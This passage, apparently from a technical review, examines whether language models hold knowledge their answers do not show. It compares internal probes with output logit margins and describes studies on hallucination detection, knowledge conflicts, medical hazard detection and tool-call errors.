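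Unlike external scores such as P(True), the probe was trained on labelled examples, so part of its lead may reflect what it learned about plausible authors or record labels. That explanation works less well for the correct answers that never appeared in the samples. Most of the probe's correct training examples were answers the model gave readily, which should, if anything, have taught it to prefer likely answers. However, ranking the correct answer first is sometimes easier than it sounds, because 1,000 samples can contain few distinct wrong answers. The Volvo question produced only four.

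This hidden knowledge was of limited practical use. The models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly with ordinary decoding and 23.7% when the probe was used to choose among the 1,000 samples. Adding the correct answer wherever the samples lacked it raised the probe-based figure to 32.0%.

### Facts that are hard to reach

A model may fail to produce a stored fact without anything suppressing it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without examining the models' internals. They count a fact as encoded if the model usually supplies it when given the original passage up to where the fact appears. They count it as known only if the model can also answer four questions about it, with two wordings in each direction (for example, from a band to the club where it first played, and from the club to the band).

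GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33%. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals.

Even meaningless text in place of reasoning can help a model answer factual questions. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a set of hard factual questions rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2%. Part of that gain came from turning reasoning mode on, but repeating the phrase worked better than including it once, so the extra computation also contributed. Real reasoning helped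 more, largely because the model recalled related facts as it reasoned. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can also train a model to reliably give a correct answer it rarely gave before, provided it sometimes finds that answer by itself.

These results support the claim that models store more information than they output, but they are poor evidence for internal conflict, because a fact the model has not yet retrieved isn't competing for the output.

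### A verdict lost at the threshold

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied a model whose answers were uninformative, though its hidden states contained a great deal of information. They gave the 600-million-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to answer YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it didn't. The 600 problems combined 30 proof structures with 20 topics. Each had one valid conclusion and one "foil", which differed from it by a single change of meaning, usually a switch between positive and negative.

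The model answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions, half of which were foils (invalid conclusions), so its accuracy was 50%. It also answered YES to 503 more foils that a program had generated by fixed rules. Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on 29 of the 30 proof structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. The probe separated valid conclusions from foils with an AUC of 0.964.

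Many studies would have stopped there and reported a large body of hidden knowledge. Villuri and colleagues also looked at the last step before the answer, the margin between the two logits:

m = z(YES) − z(NO)

If the model has to choose between these two words, it picks YES whenever m is above zero. The margin needs no probe or training, and it separated valid conclusions from foils with an AUC of 0.887, so most of the information about validity had reached the output. But every margin was positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The model would therefore pick YES for foils too, though usually by a smaller margin than for valid conclusions.

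The fix is to answer YES only when m exceeds a threshold τ. Villuri and colleagues fitted τ on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one. With τ at about 2.93, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid.

Showing the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The ranking of the conclusions stayed largely the same. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margin could achieve, so reasoning probably added new computation.

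Training on human preferences does not fully explain the model's habit of saying yes, because the version without that training already had a large offset of 2.6 standard deviations. The offset also depended heavily on the prompt. Across 90 combinations of five models with various wordings, meaningful answer labels and option orders, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (a rank correlation of −0.93), but how well the margin ranked conclusions changed much less.

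A constant bias towards YES that outweighs evidence for NO would be an internal conflict. But the same bias is present when the conclusion is valid and YES is right, so finding it in the network would not show which answers are wrong.

### Telling the three regimes apart

When a model's answers carry no information, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations by comparing the margin with a probe.

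| Regime | AUC of the output margin | AUC of the probe | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A fitted threshold or worked examples |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | A method with access to the internals |
| Absent | Low | About as low | Nothing available inside the model |

"Concealed" here means that the model has computed the verdict but comparing the YES and NO logits does not reveal it; the term does not imply that the model intends to hide it.

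In one problem, for example, the valid conclusion is "the application builds successfully and CI marks the module as tested", where CI is an automated testing system. The foil only swaps "application" and "module". Suppose the margin is 3.3 for the valid conclusion and 2.5 for the foil. (These margins are invented, but their size is realistic for this model.) The model answers YES to both, giving YES about 27 times the probability of NO for the valid conclusion and 12 times for the foil. Subtracting 2.93 from each margin leaves +0.37 and −0.43, so the answers become YES and NO, which are correct. This pair therefore fits the miscalibrated regime.

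If both margins had been 2.9 while a probe scored the valid conclusion at 0.9 and the foil at 0.1, the pair would have fitted the concealed regime. If the probe had instead scored both at 0.5, the pair would not have shown any sign that the model had worked out the answer. A single pair can fit any of these patterns by chance, so the diagnosis requires AUCs over many items. The threshold also has to come from items with the same prompt format. When Villuri and colleagues applied the threshold to a wording whose offset differed by two standard deviations, accuracy was only 63 to 75%.

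Some failures fit none of the three regimes. When the prompt asked for "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, the margin of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 had an AUC of 0.03 with one ordering of the options, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. No threshold can fix that, because the model has swapped the two letters.

### A maze where the test finds nothing

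A logic foil can look wrong even without its premises. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, so the conclusion alone supplied much of the signal in the original experiment. When the foils swapped roles within a sentence, the probe's AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, which is better evidence that the model had checked the reasoning.

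A second task removes this shortcut. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes moves such as "3 units left" and "2 units up", and the model has to say whether a proposed final position is correct. Every wrong position is the true endpoint of some other path of the same length, so the position alone does not indicate whether it is correct. A probe that saw only the proposed position scored 0.500.

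Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581. Villuri and colleagues classify this as absence, because the model apparently could not track the ant, leaving little for a probe to recover. So the method doesn't find hidden knowledge every time a model answers badly.

On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. Of the study's results, this one best supports the idea that the model knows more than it says. The gap of 0.118 is larger than any in the logic experiments, and the margin is not far above chance, so most of what the probe could read had not reached the output.

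### How much remains hidden

The gap between probe and margin shrank in larger models on the logic task.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, choosing only YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC, output margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

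The largest model's free answers got worse because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Comparing those responses with the probe would have made this failure to follow the answer format look like hidden knowledge.

A small gap between the probe and the model's answers remains. The 4-billion-parameter model made 82 errors, and the probe was right on 63% of them, or about 52. The overall accuracies imply that the probe was also wrong on about 30 conclusions that the model judged correctly. This pattern looks at least as much like what Liu and colleagues call heterogeneity as like concealed knowledge.

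The threshold account can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured, because K compares answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. Checking a short proof also makes different demands from recalling an obscure record label. The comparison between a probe and the model's own output scores does carry over. On the logic task, the probe's AUC was about 9% higher than the margin's in the smallest model and about 1% higher in the largest, both far below the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. Villuri and colleagues tested only synthetic English problems and models with up to 8 billion parameters, so the probe's remaining advantage could be larger elsewhere.

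Final logits can contain more information than the answer requires. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed pictures to three models and asked questions with one-word answers, such as whether the picture contained a blue sphere. From the scores of the leading candidate tokens, they could reliably predict the sphere's size and material, which the question had not mentioned. The models had no reason to conceal the material, and much else that a probe can read may also be left over from processing the input rather than concealed.

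### Whether an outside model does as well

A probe might predict a model's errors by detecting that the question is hard, which another model's hidden states could also reveal. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. One probe used that model's own hidden states at the end of the question, before it answered, and the others used different models' hidden states for the same question. They say the model has privileged knowledge if its own hidden states give the best predictions.

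On the full test sets, a model's own states had no consistent advantage. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe on Gemma could predict Llama's success by predicting Gemma's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore kept the trained probes but tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

An advantage of about 5% then appeared on factual questions, and none on mathematics. The 5% is a share of the distance to a perfect score:

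gap closed = (own AUC − best outside AUC) / (1 − best outside AUC)

A later version of the test added a 32-billion-parameter model. In that version, Gemma's own probe beat the best outside probe on TriviaQA by 0.034 AUC, or 6.8% of the gap between the outside probe and a perfect score. These figures imply an AUC of about 0.53 for Gemma's own probe and about 0.50 for the outside one. The difference is statistically significant, but a detector with an AUC of 0.53 is almost useless. The figures are averages over layers, and picking the best layer roughly doubled the difference.

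The test may also put the outside probes at a disadvantage. If an outside probe partly tracks whether its own model will succeed, it will predict poorly on exactly the questions where the two models disagree. The mathematics results count against this as a full explanation, because the outside probes should have had the same disadvantage there, yet they did as well or better.

The factual advantage grew from the early-to-middle layers onwards, which fits the idea that each model succeeds and fails at retrieving different facts. But familiarity with the topic accounts for much of the basic signal. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, the probes kept 54 to 75% of their above-chance performance. *Grounding Probes* (2026) applies the outside approach to detecting unsupported statements in text written from source material. Probes on the hidden states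 of four "observer" models, which only read the text, reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.89, so this kind of error can evidently be detected without access to the model that made it.

### Missed medical hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden knowledge in medical cases, where errors could be fatal, and tried to use it. They gave models 400 patient messages and case descriptions. Three physicians judged that 144 of these contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. Qwen 2.5 7B recommended urgent action for 65 of the 144 (45.1%). A linear probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%.

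Basu and colleagues subtract the detection rate from the AUC and report a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions. But AUC covers all thresholds, while the detection rate describes only one and ignores false alarms. In the logic experiment, the smallest Qwen3's margin had an AUC of 0.89, yet the model caught none of the 600 foils. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified about 96% of the cases correctly, and the model answered 281 of 400 correctly, or 70%.

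Part of the remaining gap arose because the study searched the answers for phrases like "call your doctor" and missed equivalent advice addressed to a care coordinator, such as contacting the patient's provider. A better search raised the detection rate to 72.9%.

The probe's task may also have been easier than the model's. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only distinguished invented cases from real ones would detect 92% of the hazards and have an AUC of about 0.83. The probe's AUC was already 0.96 at layer 0, before most of the model's computation, which suggests that the probe relied heavily on vocabulary and style. The model may still have encoded the relevant knowledge, but 98.2% is a poor estimate of how much.

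Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards by changing the models' internal computation. They used Qwen for three and Steerling-8B for the fourth. Steerling-8B routes its computation through thousands of named medical concepts, which people can turn up or down. The table gives the best result for each method.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
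|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard concepts (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Same change to random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raising 20 sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting layer 22 towards "detected" cases | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Shifting layer 23 towards "detected" cases, more strongly | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Steerling's row uses only the physician-written cases. Its best result came from switching off the hazard concepts, which makes little sense as a way to use knowledge of hazards, and changing random concepts worked about as well. Changing the autoencoder features had no effect on any decision, although thousands of them correlated with hazards. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change.

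The last two methods add a direction that points from the average missed hazard towards the average detected one. They helped only at high strength, and even then left at least three-quarters of the errors in place. At moderate strength, a random direction made things worse, so the chosen direction carried some useful information. The researchers ran out of computing time before repeating that control at the highest strength. They also tested the direction on the same hazards they used to calculate it, and the comparison doesn't count new false alarms on harmless messages, so even the figure of 19 errors corrected out of 79 may overstate the benefit.

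If the probe had detected a judgment that some mechanism later overrode, strengthening that judgment should have corrected more of the errors. The probe may instead have detected information that the model never used in its decision. Basu and colleagues propose using the probe as a separate monitor that refers doubtful cases to a person, which would work whether or not the model uses the information.

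### Controls for a claim of hidden knowledge

A probe first has to predict correctness better than the question alone does. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) notes that if a test mixes easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training ended, nearly all the right answers will be about the past, and a probe can predict correctness by detecting a date. To prevent this, the study adds obscure older questions that the model gets wrong. It also trains a classifier on features such as year, topic, length and keywords, and counts only the improvement that the hidden states provide over that classifier.

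Probes also need to be compared with classifiers that use only the visible answer. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them, a classifier using ten features of the answer's text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947 for the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.818 for a classifier using hidden states. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which anyone could see. The share of conclusions labelled correct also depended on the grading method, at 15.7% with keyword matching and 5.5% with careful grading by two stronger models. Keyword-based labels partly measure wording, so a probe can learn to predict them without detecting truth.

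The next comparison is between the probe and the model's own output scores. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the logit margin, with a threshold fitted on the same labelled examples as the probe. For an open question, P(True) and similar scores are used to rank several candidate answers, preferably after some training of those scores too. A probe on an outside model's hidden states should then do worse than one on the model's own, including on questions where the two models differ. Otherwise the probe may be detecting only that a question is difficult.

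To claim that the model overrode the right answer, researchers also need a causal test. Strengthening the information that the probe detects should correct errors more often than a random change of the same size does, without simply pushing every answer the same way.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise what a request requires of an AI agent, for example whether it must look something up or change something in the outside world. The probes classified 92.5 to 94.8% of new requests correctly. On requests with misleading wording, they beat the best text-based classifier by about 20 points or more, which is good evidence that they detect more than keywords. The models themselves did substantially worse when asked to name the categories. But the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models saw only four examples of a scheme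 with its own rules, such as never counting "find a hotel" as a booking. Some of the gap may exist only because the models had not learned the labels.

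## Conflict signals as a test for hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. It can occur whether or not the model has the right answer stored. If the model has no answer stored, the best response would be to say that it doesn't know. Mechanisms inside the model can still conflict in that case, but the conflict is between declining and answering rather than between a true answer and a false one.

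### Declining or inventing

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes this conflict in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models. By default, the model responds that it can't answer. Features that respond to known entities suppress this default, which lets the model answer. When those features activate by mistake on a name the model knows too little about, it invents an answer.

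Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features with similar roles in Gemma 2 and used them to change the model's behaviour. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had models with 2 and 9 billion parameters complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". If a model got at least two facts about an entity right, they called the entity known, and if it got every fact wrong, unknown. They then scored each sparse autoencoder feature by

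s = (share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it)

and, for features that detect unknown entities, by the same difference with its sign reversed. A few features separated the groups well for all four types of entity. In the smaller model, one responds to "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to the made-up "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine", and even to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The best ones appear around the middle layers.

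To test whether these features affect the model's behavior, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they added the "unknown" direction to the residual stream, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they altered the weights so that no component could write in that direction, refusals fell sharply. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, though in one case the model invented a baseball career and a date of birth for Wilson Brown. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream, so these results show what adding the directions can do, but not how strongly the model normally uses them. The drop in refusals after the weights were altered is better evidence that the model normally uses the "unknown" direction. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1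 8B.

The "unknown" feature appears both to promote a refusal and to weaken recall of facts that might compete with the refusal. Heads that extract facts about an entity attend more to its name when the entity is familiar to the model. Adding the "unknown" direction at the name reduced that attention even for familiar entities.

This contest clearly matters for hallucination, but a conflict score might still miss hallucinations. If a misfire switches off the refusal, little opposes the invented answer. A correct refusal on a half-familiar name could show more conflict than the invention would. This is a prediction, because neither study measured the opposing contributions to the output. The recognition signal seems more useful, since it carries information about whether the model knows the entity, however strongly the refusal and the answer compete later.

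Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs of error when the model chose to answer a question. In an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, one feature was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, but it was a weak detector, with an AUC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to statements such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation," so it seems to represent something like missing information.

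### Contested facts and missing facts

It is hard to be sure that a model never learned the answer to a real question. In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) avoided this problem by inventing 1,600 entities with names like E000836 and giving each a random five-digit code. They taught the codes to Qwen2.5-3B by training adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The model then had a stored code for E000836 but none for E002000, which they left out of training.

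In one account, each stored fact is an attractor, a region that the model's hidden state moves towards as it processes a question. A prompt that contradicts the fact pulls the hidden state away from that region. A model that has never seen the entity has no such region for it. On this account, a conflict and an invention are different failures, even if both end in a confident wrong answer.

Whether a stored code competed with one in the prompt depended on how the model had learned it. After training on a single question format, the model recalled every code in that format and none when Liang and colleagues reworded the question. When the prompt supplied a different code, the model did not answer with the stored one in any of 360 trials. With adapters in its MLPs trained on 53 formats, the model recalled every code however the question was worded. But it could no longer read an unfamiliar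 entity's code from the prompt, which it had done almost perfectly without the adapters.

Prompts that contradicted these well-learned codes still caused errors. The model got the first digit of the stored code right about 77% of the time, and its accuracy fell with each further digit until it was near chance. Its output entropy, a measure of how widely it spread probability over the possible digits, stayed flat, so the model didn't become less certain as its accuracy fell. The code in the prompt didn't replace the stored one either. The hidden states remained much closer to those for the stored code than to those of the unmodified model reading the same prompt. A conflict can therefore disrupt the right answer without making the model give the prompt's answer, and a test that checks only whether the model adopts the prompt's answer would miss this.

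The unmodified model correctly declined to give a code for entities it had never seen, but with any adapter active, the model produced one. One adapter gave the same code, 95991, for both E002003 and E002004.

Codes learned for other entities seem to influence such an answer. In a sample of 60 unknown entities, Liang and colleagues judged that 31 drifted into the region of another entity's code, and the model was more certain about those (an average entropy of 0.16, against 0.44 for the rest). The invented codes also matched codes from the training data 17 to 21 times as often as expected by chance. Only about 16% of these matches involved the nearest stored entity, so most probably reflect a general tendency to output familiar codes. Several wrong codes may well compete, with nothing favouring the right one.

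### Distance from what the model has stored

If an unknown entity has no region of its own, its hidden state should end up far from all the regions that exist. Liang and colleagues turned this into a detector. For each stored fact i they averaged the final-layer hidden states over several wordings of the question, which gives a centre m_i. For a new question x with hidden state h(x), the *geometric margin* is the distance to the nearest centre:

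δ(x) = min_i ‖h(x) − m_i‖

They measured the margin just before the model wrote the first digit. Despite the name, a large margin is a bad sign. The table gives averages for the model trained on many formats.

| Question | Output entropy | Geometric margin |
|---|---|---|
| Stored entity, familiar wording | 0.000 | 22 |
| Stored entity, new wording | 0.000 | 35 |
| Stored entity, prompt gives another code | 0.111 | 102 |
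| Unknown entity | 0.382 | 133 |
| Unknown entity, code given in the prompt | 0.486 | 150 |

Over all 450 questions, the margin separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.968 for entropy. The difference looks far larger if the detector must catch all 100 hallucinations about unknown entities. A threshold on entropy would then have to reject 99.5% of correct answers, while a threshold on the margin would reject none. But the single most confident hallucination sets that entropy threshold. About 13% of the hallucinations had almost no entropy, and a detector that was allowed to miss those would reject far fewer correct answers.

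The margin is a poor detector of conflict. In 96% of the conflict questions, the hidden state was nearest to the centre for the entity in the question, yet the model still made mistakes. No measurement of this kind at the first digit reached an AUC of 0.75 on these questions. Liang and colleagues also trained a small network to estimate the margin and use it to predict the chance of a correct answer. The network predicted correct answers to conflict questions with complete confidence, but the model got only 56% of them right. They argue that a detector for conflict would have to follow the hidden state over several digits.

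Another problem is that the margin requires a record of everything the model has memorised. Such a record exists for 1,600 invented codes, but nobody has one for a model trained on much of the internet. A test on real knowledge shows how much the margin's performance depends on this record. Liang and colleagues asked the Qwen model, without an adapter, 196 questions about capitals, official languages and continents. The margin perfectly separated the 149 correct answers from the 47 errors, with an AUC of 1.000, compared with 0.622 for entropy.

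But the centres came from the same 149 correct answers that the detector was tested on. A correct answer about France was compared with a list that included France, while an incorrect answer was compared with a list that left out its question. Closeness to the list therefore shows little more than that the question is on it, and a question is on it only if it was answered correctly, which is what the detector was supposed to find out.

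A fairer test uses centres from one kind of fact to judge another. With centres for capitals only, the AUC was 0.171 on questions about languages and 0.528 on questions about continents. The score on languages is far below chance, which means wrong answers were usually *closer* to the stored capitals than right ones were. Pooling both kinds of question gives 0.849, but a pooled AUC can exceed both of its parts when one group has more errors and larger distances overall. A network trained to estimate margins for capitals did better, with 1.000 on languages and 0.620 on continents, though errors on languages were easy to detect, since entropy also scored 1.000 there.

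The same thing happened on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The margin had an AUC of 0.858 with centres built from the model's 59 correct answers (out of 817), but only 0.476 with centres for capitals. Liang and colleagues suggest that a misconception can have a well-formed region of its own, in which case the model is close to something false that it has learned.

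The regions have to be distinct even when the record is complete. After training on a single question format, the margin was at or below chance for the MLP adapter with 1,600 entities (0.434), though it worked well with 25 to 100 entities. The best layer can also vary. In a separately trained adapter, layer 29 distinguished stored from unknown entities perfectly, but the final layer, which the main experiment uses, reached only 0.725.

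The experiment with invented codes still supports the distinction between contested and missing facts well. But given these limitations, the detector with the near-perfect scores couldn't be used on a deployed model.

### Why confidence gives less warning in larger models

Looking inside a model for signs of hallucination is more useful when its wrong answers look certain from the outside. Most wrong answers look uncertain in small models, but a larger share can look certain in larger ones. Liang and colleagues asked 12 models with 0.36 to 14 billion parameters 1,500 general-knowledge questions and counted the wrong answers with an entropy below 0.1, which means that nearly all the probability was on one token. These made up 0.3% of errors in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 21.2% in the one with 14 billion parameters, which made far fewer errors overall.

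They explain this by the gap Δ between the two highest logits. Entropy falls below 0.1 once the gap passes a threshold Δ*, typically around 5. On wrong answers, the gaps follow a roughly exponential distribution with mean Δ̄, so the share of errors past the threshold is about

C = exp(−Δ* / Δ̄)

For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the threshold is 5.50 and the mean gap is 0.86, which gives 0.2%. For the largest, the threshold is 4.75 and the mean gap is 3.01, which gives 21%. Training tends to widen the gaps, both on questions the model can answer and on those it can't. The rule isn't universal, since the SmolLM2 models had almost no confident errors at either size. The study also tested no models above 14 billion parameters.

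On confident answers, output entropy barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (an AUC of 0.54), while a linear probe on the hidden states reached 0.75, close to the score of the missing-information feature in Gemma. Both results suggest that a model carries some internal sign of a coming error, but not that the sign is a conflict between mechanisms.

### Do conflict probes detect hallucinations?

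The direct test is to train a probe on knowledge conflicts and try it on hallucinations. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) had already built a suitable probe in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*. They gave Llama-3-8B questions and a passage that either agreed with the model's stored answer or contradicted it. Using the model's internal activations, a linear classifier could distinguish the two cases with about 85% accuracy, most clearly around layers 13 to 16.

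In *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2025) reproduced the probe with about 80% accuracy, then applied it to three collections of hallucinated text. They gave Llama-3-8B a question and an answer, recorded its activations, and checked whether the probe detected a conflict when the answer was a hallucination. They reasoned that a false answer in the prompt should conflict with the model's stored knowledge.

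The probe did little better than guessing, with AUCs close to 0.5. Its accuracy was lower in layers 15 to 25, where it had been good at detecting conflicts. Accuracy reached about 65% in a few other layers. This may mean little, because one of the collections contains only hallucinations, and a probe can score well there by predicting conflict more often.

They also ran the test in the opposite direction. Following Snyder and colleagues, they trained probes to detect hallucinations in Falcon-7B's answers to general-knowledge questions, then used them to look for knowledge conflicts. A probe on the output logits had an AUC of 0.655 on hallucinations and 0.517 on conflicts. Probes on the internal activations never reached an AUC much above 0.55.

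So a probe for one doesn't work as a probe for the other. But the experiment isn't enough to show that hallucination is unrelated to conflict, because Llama was reading answers that other models had written. Its activations show how it processes another model's mistakes, and it might have answered many of those questions correctly itself. For questions on which Llama had stored no relevant facts, a false answer had nothing to conflict with. Activations recorded while Llama makes up its own answer could be quite different.

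The change of format is another possible explanation. The conflict probe was trained on short factual questions accompanied by a passage, while one of the hallucination datasets consists of dialogues and another covers subjects from finance to medicine. Orgad and colleagues found that probes for correctness often fail on new datasets even when the property stays the same. Laraspata and colleagues did not report testing the conflict probe on a second set of conflicts, so their reported results do not rule out an effect of format. In the reverse direction, the hallucination probe was weak to begin with, so there was little to transfer.

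The result does show that a ready-made conflict probe can't be used as a general hallucination detector.

### Tool calls, where the competitor is known

When an AI agent calls the wrong tool, the rival answer is easy to identify. The agent receives a list of tools, such as a weather service, and has to call one by its exact name. If training has given the model a strong preference for a name that isn't on the list, it may use that name anyway. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) count a call to a nonexistent or unsuitable tool as a hallucination in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*.

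To find a model's preferred tool name, they removed the tool list, asked for a tool call ten times and recorded how often the most common name came up. They then restored the list in two versions, both of which contained a valid answer. The correct tool had the preferred name in one version, and an unrelated name and a rewritten description in the other. For example, if the preferred name was `fetch_weather_info`, the model might now have to call `geo_obs_historical`.

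Llama-3.1-8B chose wrongly about 5% of the time when the names matched, regardless of how strong its preference was. When the names conflicted, its error rate rose from 18% for the weakest fifth of preferences to 79% for the strongest fifth.

Qi and colleagues next trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the input to distinguish matching from conflicting lists. It was right 87% of the time at its best layer. They then ranked only the conflicting inputs by the probe's score, which matters more for detecting errors. Llama-3.1-8B called a wrong tool 19.6% of the time in the lowest fifth and 81.2% in the highest, with an overall AUC of 0.84. The table compares this ranking with the one based on sampled preferences.

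| Model | Errors by probe score, lowest → highest fifth | Errors by sampled preference, lowest → highest fifth | AUC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% → 81.2% | 18.3% → 79.0% | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.8% → 63.2% | 11.2% → 63.2% | 0.88 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 17.8% → 79.4% | 16.8% → 75.4% | 0.81 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 10.2% → 61.6% | 9.5% → 60.4% | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.4% → 91.8% | 26.5% → 89.8% | 0.80 |
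| Mixtral-8x7B | 15.4% → 73.6% | 15.2% → 71.2% | 0.84 |

The two rankings spread the errors almost equally. Looking inside the model therefore seems to reveal little that ten sampled outputs would not, although the probe is cheaper because it needs only a single pass. (The AUCs are also somewhat hard to square with the spreads. With error rates of 11.8% and 63.2% in the lowest and highest of five equal groups, and rates in between for the rest, even an ideal ranking gives Llama-3.1-70B no more than about 0.85. The spreads are the safer evidence.)

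A probe like this could be reacting only to unfamiliar names. To check, Qi and colleagues gave some tools new names that still suited the model's preference, such as `retrieve_weather_data`. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama's average conflict score was 0.24 for the preferred names, 0.41 for these harmless new ones and 0.81 for the conflicting ones. Novelty therefore accounts for part of the signal, but not most of it. The score also still predicted errors among tools whose names had changed by similar amounts. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that settling the question would require changing the strength of the preference while keeping the tool list fixed.

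Some causal evidence comes from attempts to reduce the errors. Five existing methods all made the models better on the standard tool names and worse on the renamed ones. One of them, a fine-tuning method called Gorilla, cut Llama-3.1-8B's errors from 22.8% to 13.2% on standard names but raised them from 50.4% to 58.9% after renaming. It also strengthened the model's existing preferences. This result would be expected if the preference competes with the list, because strengthening the preference helps only when it is right.

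Qi and colleagues propose a method that increases attention to the tool list when the conflict score is high. On renamed tools, it reduced Llama's error rate from 50.4% to 8.6%. Averaged over two models and four standard benchmarks, the error rate fell from about 19% to 8.3% with the full method, and to 11.2% when the extra attention was applied to every input regardless of its score. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra attention itself, and a smaller part from using the conflict score to decide when to apply it. With the method in place, most of the remaining mistakes in using a correctly chosen tool were wrong values, such as a wrong date, which had depended only weakly on the model's preferences even before the fix.

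### When a competitor exists

The tool-use result and the failed transfer of conflict probes are compatible because they concern different kinds of errors. Qi and colleagues ranked only inputs in which they had arranged for a preferred name to conflict with the list, and the score indicated how strong the preference was. The hallucination collections used by Laraspata and colleagues did not guarantee a conflict. Some of the false answers may have contradicted a fact Llama had learned, and others may have concerned things it had never learned. A conflict score can therefore be informative about errors that involve a competing answer and still perform near chance on a set that mixes them with other errors.

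It also helps to know which of the conflicting sources is correct. In the tool experiment the list was always correct, so a strong stored preference predicted errors. In the experiment with five-digit codes, Liang and colleagues counted the stored code as correct and treated the prompt as the interference, so a strong memory would protect against errors. If an attacker altered the tool list, the meaning of the score would reverse again.

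A flag would also be right more often in this experiment than in ordinary use, because about half of Llama-3.1-8B's choices among the conflicting tool calls were wrong.

For an invented answer about an unknown entity, the useful evidence is instead a sign that the model doesn't recognise the entity, such as the "unknown" feature in Gemma. This sign can be present whether or not anything competes for the output. A system that tried to catch both kinds of error would probably need both signals. The studies here test them separately, on different models and tasks, so it is unclear how much one would add to the other.

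Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, take a more ambitious view, in which hallucinations in general arise from a conflict between two pathways. One relies on strong associations from training, and the other works out what the words mean in context. In their example, a user at a concert sees a bass and asks whether it is a fish, and OLMo 2 says yes. In another, a question about the lesser-known Elon Ganor triggers the association with Elon Musk. They trace each answer through the layers, build a network of the concepts involved, and calculate

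DSS = (total strength of the correct contextual pathways) / (total strength of all active pathways)

If the correct pathways have a strength of 2 and the misleading ones have a strength of 3, the score is 0.4. Hallucination rates were lower when average scores were higher, with a correlation of −0.863.

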